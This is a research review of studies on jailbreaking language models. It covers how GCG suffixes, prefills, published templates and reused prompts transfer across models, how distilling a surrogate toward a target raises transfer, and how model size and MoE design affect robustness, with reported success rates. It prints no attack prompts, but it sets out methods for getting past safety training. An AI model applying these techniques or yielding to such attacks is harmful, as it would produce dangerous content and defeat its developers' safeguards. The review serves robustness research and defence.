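*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search program that many later studies of suffixes use. GCG repeatedly replaces tokens in the suffix, using the source model's gradients to find candidates and keeping the one that makes an agreeable opening most likely. To find suffixes that work across requests and models, the team combined the scores from 25 harmful requests and several source models, so a replacement had to help across the whole set. The source models were 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco,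 two families of dense chat models. The team then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 other requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes tuned on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
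| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as answered if any of the four suffixes worked, and PaLM 2 made eight attempts at each prompt. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the same test, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. A single short suffix worked less than half the time on every closed model.

The choice of Vicuna as a source model may partly explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable and Claude 2 barely affected. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it had learned to imitate a close relative of GPT-3.5. However, Anthropic's safety training may simply have been better. Zou and colleagues also noticed that success on the closed models rose during the first half of a search and then fell, even though the suffix still fitted its source models well.

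### Attempts to repeat the result

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes from the same program on 13 open-weight dense models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (now titled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*). They judged responses with Llama Guard, a trained classifier, instead of searching for refusal phrases, and measured how many percentage points a suffix added to the success rate compared with using no suffix. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco had some effect on two models, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On average, they added nothing on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

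The team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They therefore object to the word "universal", but allow that suffixes with broad transfer may exist. GCG met neither of their two criteria. They count a suffix as transferring consistently only if it works on most of the other models, and call the method reliable only if most runs of the search produce a good suffix.

Suffixes did not transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat in either direction, even though the models are closely related. However, suffixes tuned on the 13-billion-parameter model added only 4 points on that model itself, so their failure on the smaller model reflects the weakness of the search program more than any difference between the two models. The failure of the Vicuna suffixes on Llama 2 is better evidence, because Zou and colleagues had found that GCG works on nearly every request to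 Vicuna.

Meade and colleagues scored the suffixes on the same requests they had used to tune them, which should inflate the measured success rate. But they took only one short response to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, and a single response can easily miss a jailbreak that works some of the time. Angell and colleagues later found that for nearly one jailbreak prompt in five, ten responses from the same model ranged from a score of zero to a fully harmful answer.

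A model's safety training made a clearer difference than its family. The six models trained with preference optimisation resisted suffixes from other models and were hard to break directly. Models with only supervised fine-tuning often refused requests without a suffix just as reliably, but suffixes broke them quickly. Starling came from an academic group and resisted about as well as the models from Google and Meta, so a large company's resources are probably not the whole explanation. The models also differed in their training data, which the comparison cannot rule out as a cause.

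### Why a suffix fails on a second model

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes failed transfer to overfitting. A long enough search finds strings that exploit quirks of the source model's parameters, and other models do not share those quirks.

To test this, they measured how much each part of a prompt affects the model's reading of the user's intent. They added a sentence about intent with its last word missing, deleted parts of the prompt in turn, and recorded how much the model's prediction for the missing word changed. In a plain request for bomb-making instructions, the two most influential words accounted for 58% of the total effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With a GCG suffix attached, they accounted for 15% and the suffix for 63%. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, which refused the request, the suffix's share fell to 35% and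 the two words' share rose to 26%. The share for text added by PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, also fell, from 67% on the 7B model to 43% on the 13B model.

Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share on the source model from 63% to 40%, so the effect depended on the order of the tokens as well as on which tokens they were. All these figures come from worked examples of one request, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. Zou and colleagues had already seen transfer fall during long searches, which independently supports the explanation.

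Overfitting does not explain why some suffixes do transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an answer in the refusal direction. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four dense models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and calculated how far each suffix moved the model's activations away from refusal:

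push = a · v − a′ · v

Here v is the refusal direction, and a and a′ are the activations without and with the suffix. If v = (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activations from (3, 4) to (1, 6), the push is 3 − 1 = 2. The activations also move at right angles to v, by 6 − 4 = 2.

Suffixes that pushed a model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction transferred best. Shifts perpendicular to that direction mattered less, and their effect varied by model. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly before a suffix was added were the easiest to jailbreak with a suffix tuned for another request. Similarity in meaning between the request used for tuning and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in transfer success within any model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were tuned for but worked on others.

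Suffixes tuned on Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than suffixes tuned on Qwen worked on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker safety training. Suffixes tuned on a model that is harder to break might well be stronger, but the asymmetry may also only reflect Qwen's weakness as a target, since Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing suffixes from both models on the same third model.

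### Measuring strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues ran the most systematic test of when transfer happens. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to the 313 StrongREJECT requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 dense chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They collected ten responses per prompt from each model, about two million in total. Because every model received the same prompts, they could compare all 380 ordered pairs of source and target models.

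They use two measurements to predict transfer. The first is a prompt's strength on the source model, which is its mean score over the ten responses, so a strong prompt has to work fairly consistently there. To count as a success on the target, a prompt needs only one response that scores at least 0.5.

The second measurement is the similarity of the two models. Since activations from different networks are not directly comparable, Angell and colleagues compare which prompts each model treats as alike. They pass 10,000 harmless instructions through a model, take one vector for each from about four fifths of the way through the layers, and link every instruction to the 100 others whose vectors are closest. Two models are similar if they produce many of the same links:

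similarity = links in both graphs / links in at least one graph

If two small graphs have four links each and share two, there are six distinct links, and the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Rotating or rescaling a model's vectors doesn't change the similarity, and the measure works for models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Because the instructions are harmless, the similarity should mostly reflect how the models represent ordinary language, not how they refuse.

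The team used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful prompt had a higher strength on the source than every failed one.

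Prediction improved with similarity. High similarity seems to be sufficient for good prediction but not necessary, since no very similar pair had a low AUROC but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of them are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The resulting 15 distinct pairs are too few for a firm conclusion about scale.

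A target can have a high AUROC even if it answers very few of the prompts, as long as those few were the strongest on the source, so AUROC does not measure the chance that a borrowed prompt will work. Part of every score presumably comes from differences between prompts that affect all models, since some requests are milder than others and some of the 33 strategies are poor. The team also averaged the two directions for each pair, so the 380 ordered pairs yield only 190 distinct values, which cannot show whether small models predict large ones better than the reverse.

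### Training a surrogate to resemble its target

If similarity causes transfer, making a surrogate more like its target should make attacks found on the surrogate work better on the target. An attacker could do this without sending the target any suspicious prompts. Angell and colleagues collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and fine-tuned the surrogate to imitate them, a process called distillation. They added 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals to the training data to preserve its safety behaviour.

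Three models were trained by distillation to imitate a model from a different family: Qwen2.5-7B imitated Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B imitated Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B. In the last pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from agreeing on about 44% of each instruction's nearest neighbours to agreeing on 59%. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distillation within a family hardly changed similarity, perhaps because models in the same family already share so much of their training.

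Transfer improved in all three pairs. Prompts from the fixed set that were strong on the surrogate scored higher on the target after distillation than before, at every cut-off the team used for "strong". The team also ran GCG on each surrogate before and after distillation, and the suffixes from the distilled version always transferred better.

This is the best evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, because the team changed similarity deliberately. But the similarity figures are probably somewhat inflated, since the 10,000 instructions used to measure it come from the same collection as the 52,000 used for training. The rise in transfer is not inflated in this way, because it was measured on different prompts. Still, any such fine-tuning may have made the surrogate a better source. Training it on a third model's answers would test this, since transfer to the original target should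 rise less if similarity matters.

Angell and colleagues conclude that safety training alone cannot remove such shared weaknesses, and they recommend separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

### Reusing prompts that already exist

People can also reuse jailbreaks without training a surrogate or running a gradient search. Public collections hold many old prompts, which people can try unchanged on a newer model or adapt to it. Only reusing a prompt unchanged is transfer in the strict sense, because adapting it uses feedback from the target. An adapted prompt's success therefore depends on both the old prompt and the new search.

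In *GUARD*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) automate the second approach. They collected 78 prompts from a public site, many of which developers had since trained against, and sorted their contents by function. Language models then assembled new scenarios from the parts and revised them based on the target's responses. The method's average success rate was 82% across eight models, including Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.7. The method counts a response as a likely success if it differs enough from a refusal. Vague or useless answers can meet that standard, so 82% is probably too high.

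Shukla and colleagues transfer a learned preference among 70 known jailbreaks, without changing the prompts themselves. After each trial request, their bandit algorithm raises the probability of choosing the jailbreaks that have worked. The attacker can run this learning stage on one model and then use the resulting probabilities to pick jailbreaks for another.

| Preference learned on | Target | ASR on the target |
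|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | about 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | about 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 4B | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 1B | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grok, a closed model from xAI | 21% |

Preferences learned on small models worked almost as well on a large model as preferences learned on the large model itself. Those learned on Llama 3.3 70B also worked as well on Gemma 3 27B as those learned on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It seems more likely that a few of the 70 jailbreaks work on nearly all these models, and can be identified by testing on almost any one of them, than that transfer depends on similarity between particular models.

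The percentages are high partly because the models often answered these requests without any jailbreak. Gemma 3 27B also served as the judge, so in four rows of the table it assessed its own responses. Shukla and colleagues describe the Grok result as preliminary. It varied with the settings and the time of day, and the service's filters may have blocked prompts that would have worked on the model alone.

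An attacker also doesn't need to practice on the target domain. Leaving out all trial requests from that domain, such as healthcare or finance, changed average success by at most about six points.

### One source and 45 targets

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of targets. It optimised attacks on one dense model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tried them on 45 others, nine of them closed. Each test used 169 prompts covering many combinations of harm, setting and attack type.

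The search works on the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and a final step converts the result back into text. One version of the search looks for stable prompts that make the source model as likely as possible to comply. The other looks for sensitive prompts, for which a small change would greatly change the source model's behaviour. The transfer figures below are averages of the two versions.

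| Target | Stable version | Sensitive version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 48.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 52.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 36.3% | 51.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 53.5% | 76.1% | 64.8% |

Claude models resisted best, at 17.5 to 24.2%. Their weights may deserve only part of the credit, because Anthropic can filter what reaches them. Openness alone does not explain the differences, though. Two small Llama 3.2 models, at 24.0 and 26.1%, did better than every OpenAI and Google service in the test. (The name "Gemma-3-9B" is doubtful, since Google's original Gemma 3 release had no model of that size.)

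Attacks worked about as often on models from the source's family as on other models. The average success rate was 44% on the five other Qwen2.5 models and 46% on the 26 open-weight models from other developers. This is compatible with the results on similarity, because *JailBound* reports how often attacks work, while Angell and colleagues measured how well one model's results predict another's. Attacks can have a low success rate on a resistant model from the same family even if its results are easy to predict.

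The sensitive prompts transferred better than the stable ones to all 45 targets, although the stable ones were usually stronger on the model they were tuned for. *JailBound* suggests, without testing it directly, that the most aggressive prompts overfit the source model. This would agree with Lin and colleagues' explanation.

Transferred attacks succeeded most often against OpenChat-3.6-8B, at 67.7%, but attacks optimised directly on it averaged only 24.6%. Vicuna-7B shows a smaller gap in the same direction, 64.8% against 46.8%. These gaps are surprising because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who never saw it. Either the direct search worked poorly on these models, or converting the attacks back into text distorted the results. In a separate check on the source model, the conversion alone lowered success from 37.1% to 30.3%. The broad ranking of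 targets is probably sound, but differences of a few points mean little, and each rate also has a sampling error of up to seven or eight points either way.

### Small models as screens for large ones

Transfer can also help the defender. If prompts that break a large model tend to break a small one too, a hosting company can screen each incoming prompt by trying it on a small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built such a screen in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

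They began by generating 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three dense models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and running them on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied considerably, but the number of unsafe responses from a small model still differed recognisably between jailbreak prompts and harmless ones. The screen therefore has small models draft several responses to each prompt, then gives the prompt and drafts to an existing safety classifier. The large model runs only if the prompt passes this check.

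The drafts reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with showing the classifier the prompt alone. They reduced it by an average of 17.4% compared with waiting for the large model's real response, and cut the time taken by 97% with a 70-billion-parameter target. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. But the standard deviations, about 33 and 45 percentage points, were as large as the first average and far larger than the second, so the screen must have helped greatly in some combinations of attack and model and little or not at all in others. The averages cover GCG and AutoDAN but leave out PAIR, the study's third attack method.

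This kind of screening can work even if the two models do not share a flaw. The smallest models have little safety training and may comply with almost any request they understand, in which case their drafts reveal the purpose of a disguised request. But if a request is in a cipher that only the large model can read, the drafts would be meaningless and the classifier would have nothing to detect. Large models may also be most vulnerable to encoded requests, if Wei and colleagues are right about mismatched generalisation.

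### Mixture-of-experts models as sources and targets

Angell and colleagues tested only dense models and listed MoE models as a subject for future work. The open-weight models that Meade, Lin, Ball and their colleagues tested were also dense. *JailBound* includes three open-weight MoE models among its targets, and the table compares them with dense models from the same developers.

| Target | Design | Stable version | Sensitive version | Average |
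|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 47.3% | 62.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 41.1% | 63.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 52.7% | 68.5% | 60.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | MoE | 28.1% | 38.7% | 33.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Dense | 35.7% | 53.1% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Dense | 46.0% | 65.6% | 55.8% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral 8x7B | MoE | 49.3% | 68.5% | 58.9% |
| Dolphin-Mistral 7B | Dense | 43.5% | 58.3% | 50.9% |

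Attacks from a dense source model can work on MoE targets, but the comparison shows no consistent effect of sparse design. The Qwen MoE model is between its two dense relatives, Mixtral is below both of its dense relatives, and the Dolphin version of Mixtral is above the dense Dolphin model. These models also differ in age, size and training.

Dolphin's developers trained the refusals out of Mixtral, yet 41% of the transferred attacks failed on Dolphin. Few of those failures can have been ordinary refusals. Some prompts were probably too garbled to answer after being converted into text, so the attacks in this test would succeed well under 100% of the time even against a model with no safeguards.

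Two of the 15 models that Shukla and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, are MoE models. The jailbreaks that worked best on these two differed from those that worked best on the other models, so an attacker who picked jailbreaks based on results from Gemma or Llama would probably choose poorly for gpt-oss. OpenAI's safety training is a more likely cause of this difference than the MoE architecture. Audits of deployed models add isolated cases, including an old prompt that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a single prompt tried on 23 models.

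Much less is known about how well attacks transfer from MoE models. A gradient search on an MoE model might produce suffixes that depend on that model's particular routing, and these could transfer badly for the reason Lin and colleagues give. Alternatively, the abrupt switches between experts might prevent the search from fitting the source too closely, and the suffixes could then transfer better. The suffix experiments described here all used dense sources, so they do not show which happens. Nor do they show whether two MoE models share more jailbreaks with each other than with dense models, or whether similar routing would increase transfer beyond the effect of similar representations.

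Existing methods could answer these questions. The similarity measure needs only one vector per instruction from the residual stream, which MoE and dense models both have. Qwen3-32B, a dense model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model from the same generation, would be a natural first pair to compare. If attacks from a third model transferred equally well to both after controlling for similarity, MoE design would probably matter little for transfer at that size. Extending the result to Kimi K3 would still be a guess, because Mixtral, the largest open-weight MoE target in *JailBound*, has less than a fiftieth of Kimi K3's parameters.

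## Comparisons of small and large models in the same family

Most experiments on how refusals fail used models far smaller than Kimi K3. How well their results apply to the largest open-weight models depends partly on whether refusals become more robust as models grow, which varies by attack. Larger models in a family often refuse more harmful requests made without a jailbreak, and in some studies they resist jailbreak prompts much better. Prefills work about equally well at every size. For MoE models, it is also unclear whether robustness depends on total parameters, active parameters or general capability.

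### How the prefill study measured success

The broadest evidence on prefills comes from Struppek and colleagues (February 2026), who tested 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used ClearHarm's 179 requests with 115 prefills of their own (five variants of each of 23 kinds). Another language model wrote most of the prefills. A response counted as a success only if two judge models agreed, and neither judge saw the prefill. One rated how much the response would help someone carry out the request, and the other only labelled it harmful or harmless.

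The study's "any attack" rate counts a request as a success if any of the 115 prefills works, while its "best attack" rate counts only the five variants of the most effective kind. Suppose there are three requests and two kinds of prefill, one of which works on the first two requests and the other only on the third. The any-attack rate is 100% and the best-attack rate is 67%. The any-attack rate describes an attacker who tries every prefill, while the best-attack rate describes one who knows which kind to use and tries only its five variants.

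The team divided the baseline's 115 plain attempts into 23 groups of five and used the success rate of the most successful group as the baseline's best-attack rate. Because the groups differ only by chance, this slightly overstates what five plain attempts usually achieve and so understates the benefit of prefills.

Prefills still made attacks much more successful. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, gave a harmful response to 9% of the requests in 115 plain attempts and, with prefills, to every request. For five of six large recent models, at least one attack succeeded on 96% or more of the requests. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, an MoE model with 80 billion total parameters, at 75%. Later audits also tried prefills on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

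The three most effective kinds of prefill had average success rates of 67 to 74% across the six models, while the three least effective averaged 15 to 20%. Prefills that mentioned the subject of the request generally worked better than generic agreement.

### Prefills and model size

| Model | Design | Plain requests, any of 115 | Prefills, any of 115 | Prefills, best kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
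| Llama 3.2 1B | Dense | 89% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 67% | 97% | 91% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Dense | 75% | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | Dense | 40% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | Dense | 66% | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 4B | Dense | 1% | 70% | 26% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 30B | MoE | 2% | 78% | 28% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | MoE | 2% | 84% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 1.5B | Dense | 75% | 95% | 87% |
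| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 70B | Dense | 63% | 96% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | MoE | 83% | 99% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning skipped | MoE | 13% | 99% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | MoE | 30% | 100% | 91% |

In most families, the any-attack rate hardly changed with size, though rates this close to 100% could hide a difference. The best-attack rate was lower, but it did not fall steadily with size either. In Qwen3's dense models, it was 82% at 0.6 billion parameters, 55% at 14 billion, and 82% again at 32 billion.

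In Llama 3, the clearest case, the larger model refused plain requests more reliably than the smaller one but was equally vulnerable to prefills. In the most successful group of five plain attempts, the 1-billion-parameter model gave a harmful response to 64% of requests and the 405-billion-parameter model to 24%. With prefills, both models reached an any-attack rate of 97%.

Robustness fell with size in Qwen3-2507 Thinking, where the any-attack rate rose from 70% to 84%. This trend depends on how the two judges' verdicts are combined. Judged separately, the smallest model already had rates of 93% and 99%, and the larger two had 97% and 100%. The judges often flagged different responses from the small model and agreed more often on the large model's. Perhaps the large model's harmful answers were more clearly harmful, but a quirk in how the judges read long reasoning could produce the same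 pattern. The rate also rose on StrongREJECT, from 54% to 86%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, so a prefill can go at the start of either. Struppek and colleagues mainly placed it at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and several other models tended to produce harmful material in their reasoning and refuse in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successful attacks, which is reasonable for open-weight models because whoever runs the model can read its reasoning.

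The two gpt-oss models behaved differently from the other models. With prefills in the reasoning, the any-attack rate was only 25% for gpt-oss-120b and 26% for gpt-oss-20b, despite a sixfold difference in total parameters. Both models usually noted that the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers made them skip their reasoning and put the prefill in the final answer, the rates rose to at least 99%. Moving the prefill therefore changed the rate by more than 70 points, far more than the roughly one-point difference between the two model sizes.

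Normally, gpt-oss-120b solved 96% of a set of mathematics problems, but almost every kind of prefill lowered this by 10 to 54 points when the model could not reason first. A prefill tailored to gpt-oss-120b lowered the score by only about 5 points and succeeded on 92% of harmful requests. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general-purpose kind of prefill succeeded on 32% of requests. Tailoring raised this to 55%, and to 84% when the team also cut the reasoning short. A low success rate with general-purpose prefills is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

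Anyone who can insert a prefill can usually also download a version of the model with its refusals removed. With five plain attempts per request, these versions succeeded on 78% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% for gpt-oss-120b. The full set of prefills reached 75%, 97% and 100%, respectively, on the original models.

The two methods differed more in the quality of the answers. GPT-5.2 compared the best response from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled response better in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the altered model's response better in 86 to 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. The comparison favours prefills, because the team picked the best of up to 115 prefilled responses but the best of five from the altered model. That advantage may partly explain the gpt-oss-120b result, but the altered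 Qwen models did better despite it. GPT-5.2 did not check whether any of the instructions would work.

### Attacks through the user message

Size seems to matter more when the attacker controls only the user message. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent each of 12 models 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak templates.

| Model | Plain requests | With templates |
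|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8% | 12.0% |

The templates seem to raise an attacker's odds of success by a similar factor at every model size. Pal compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For Qwen2.5 72B, the templates raised the odds roughly eightfold, from about 0.018 to 0.144. Across all 12 models, the factor ranged from 6 to 18. Large models had low success rates with the templates mainly because their rates were already low without them, the same advantage Llama 3 405B showed on plain requests. The factors for large models are rough, since a rate of 1.8% is only about seven responses out of 400, and a few errors by the judge could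 account for most of those seven.

Pal ran compressed versions of the models with up to 7 billion parameters on his own account, but accessed the larger ones through hosting services, which may add filters. The models also used different sampling settings, and the Llama models came from two generations. The judge agreed with a human reviewer less often on the models with the highest success rates, most of which were small. When Pal subtracted every response that was neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, the small models, excluding the unusually robust Phi-3.5-mini, still had an average success rate of about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones. Judging errors alone probably do not explain the gap, but the difference in hosting might explain part of it.

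The earlier *HarmBench* (2024) tested four attack methods on six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Differences between families were substantial. Pal suggests that his results differ partly because he included much smaller models. That cannot be the main reason, since Qwen2.5's largest fall in attack success, from 51% to 13%, came between 7 and 72 billion parameters, nearly the same range that *HarmBench* covered. The type of attack is a likelier cause. Developers can train against published templates, while a suffix search produces new text for each model. Pal cites a study of dense models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in which the success rate of such a search rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

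In *JailBound*, Wu and colleagues found a third pattern, in which mid-sized models were the most vulnerable within their families: 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. One possible explanation is that small models process elaborate prompts too poorly to answer them well, while large ones are better at detecting the prompts' harmful purpose. Uneven safety training could also explain the pattern.

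### How training confounds size

Developers rarely give every model in a family the same safety training. They may use different data, spend more effort on the flagship, or train small models to imitate large ones. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models give harmful responses to programming requests less often. It suggests that size itself may not be the cause, because organisations that can afford to train very large models can also afford more safety work.

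One way around this is to study models with no safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned dense models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for simple tasks, then searched for suffixes that made them give the wrong label. Size alone did not reliably make the models more robust. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest. On spam detection, however, the attack worked more often on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million, and on a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

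When Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked the classifiers and trained them on the attacked examples, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, although they needed more computation. Larger models also performed better when the adversarial text moved from the end of the input to slightly earlier, but no model of any size performed well when it moved to the very beginning. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5's chat models, which did have safety training, and found that robustness on StrongREJECT increased steadily from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They attribute this to larger models learning more from the same safety examples.

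Classifying spam is very different from refusing a dangerous request, but the results of a more direct comparison, in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), suggest the same conclusion. The paper applies the same training procedures to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and averages attack success over nine safety tests.

| Training procedure | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
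| Standard fine-tuning | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's answers | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| Extra safety stage with another model's data, then fine-tuning | 26.9% | 14.9% |

The larger model did better under all three procedures, so size seems to help when training is held roughly constant. But changing the procedure had effects just as large. When the smaller model received an extra safety stage using data it had generated, its average fell to 12.5%, almost level with the 4-billion-parameter model after standard fine-tuning. Comparing those two models without knowing how they were trained would suggest that size made no difference. Fine-tuning on another model's answers increased vulnerability, leaving the larger model more vulnerable than the smaller one was after standard fine-tuning.

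The comparison covers a narrow range of sizes, and a single test accounts for about two fifths of the improvement under standard fine-tuning. Even so, it suggests a way to reconcile the studies. Larger models may benefit more from safety training, and training them against plain requests and familiar templates will improve their resistance to those. It will not improve their resistance to prefills unless it also covers responses that begin with harmful text.

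### The gap between attacker and target

Parameter count may also be a poor measure of a model's capability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured the capability of attacker and target models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and had models write jailbreak prompts for 29 targets, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used PAIR and three similar methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

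More capable models were better attackers, and more capable targets were harder to break. Success fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. The team defines the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, the gap is about −1. In the typical fitted curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 5.6 for each unit the gap decreases, so a one-unit drop would reduce a 50% success rate to about 15%. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted results on closed reasoning models that were more capable than any of the attackers.

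Four early Llama models (Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3 at 8 billion) were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training, noting that Llama 2 often refused harmless requests too, and that Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against attacks. Later, more capable Llama models followed the general trend. The exceptions are strong evidence that training can outweigh capability. They also raise a doubt about the trend itself, because the more capable targets were mostly newer, and newer models usually have more recent safety training.

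Comparing MoE models by capability avoids having to choose between total and active parameters. But the capability gap between attacker and target describes attacks in which one model has to persuade another. A prefill involves no persuasion, which may be why Kimi K2 Thinking, a capable model, resisted plain requests but failed completely against prefills. Open weights also keep the gap small, because an attacker can remove the refusals from a copy of a strong model and use that copy to write prompts for the same model on a hosted service. New open-weight models also give attackers stronger models to use against older systems.

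### Total or active parameters

Pal's results include two MoE models. Mixtral 8x7B stores 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token. Its 41% success rate with templates falls between those of the 7- and 70-billion-parameter dense models, as one would expect if active parameters mattered. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, did about as well as the dense Qwen2.5 72B. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would be expected to do slightly worse, and one with 671 billion to do better unless the benefit of size had levelled off. Pal points out that Mixtral was also the oldest model tested, so its age alone could explain its weakness.

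The detailed results of Struppek and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, between Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Both models use 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has 16 experts per MoE layer and 109 billion total parameters, while Maverick has 128 experts and 400 billion. In 115 plain attempts, Scout gave a harmful response to 50% of ClearHarm requests and Maverick to 81%. The difference was much smaller on StrongREJECT, at 34% for Scout and 41% for Maverick. With prefills, both models exceeded 96% on ClearHarm. Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters but was no more resistant than Scout, though the two models may have had different safety training.

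The newer Qwen3 models allow a similar check because the dense 4-billion-parameter model and the 30-billion-parameter MoE model use about the same number of parameters per token. Storing more parameters again did not make the model more resistant to prefill attacks. The MoE model had the higher any-attack rate in both versions, at 78% versus 70% for Thinking and 97% versus 86% for Instruct.

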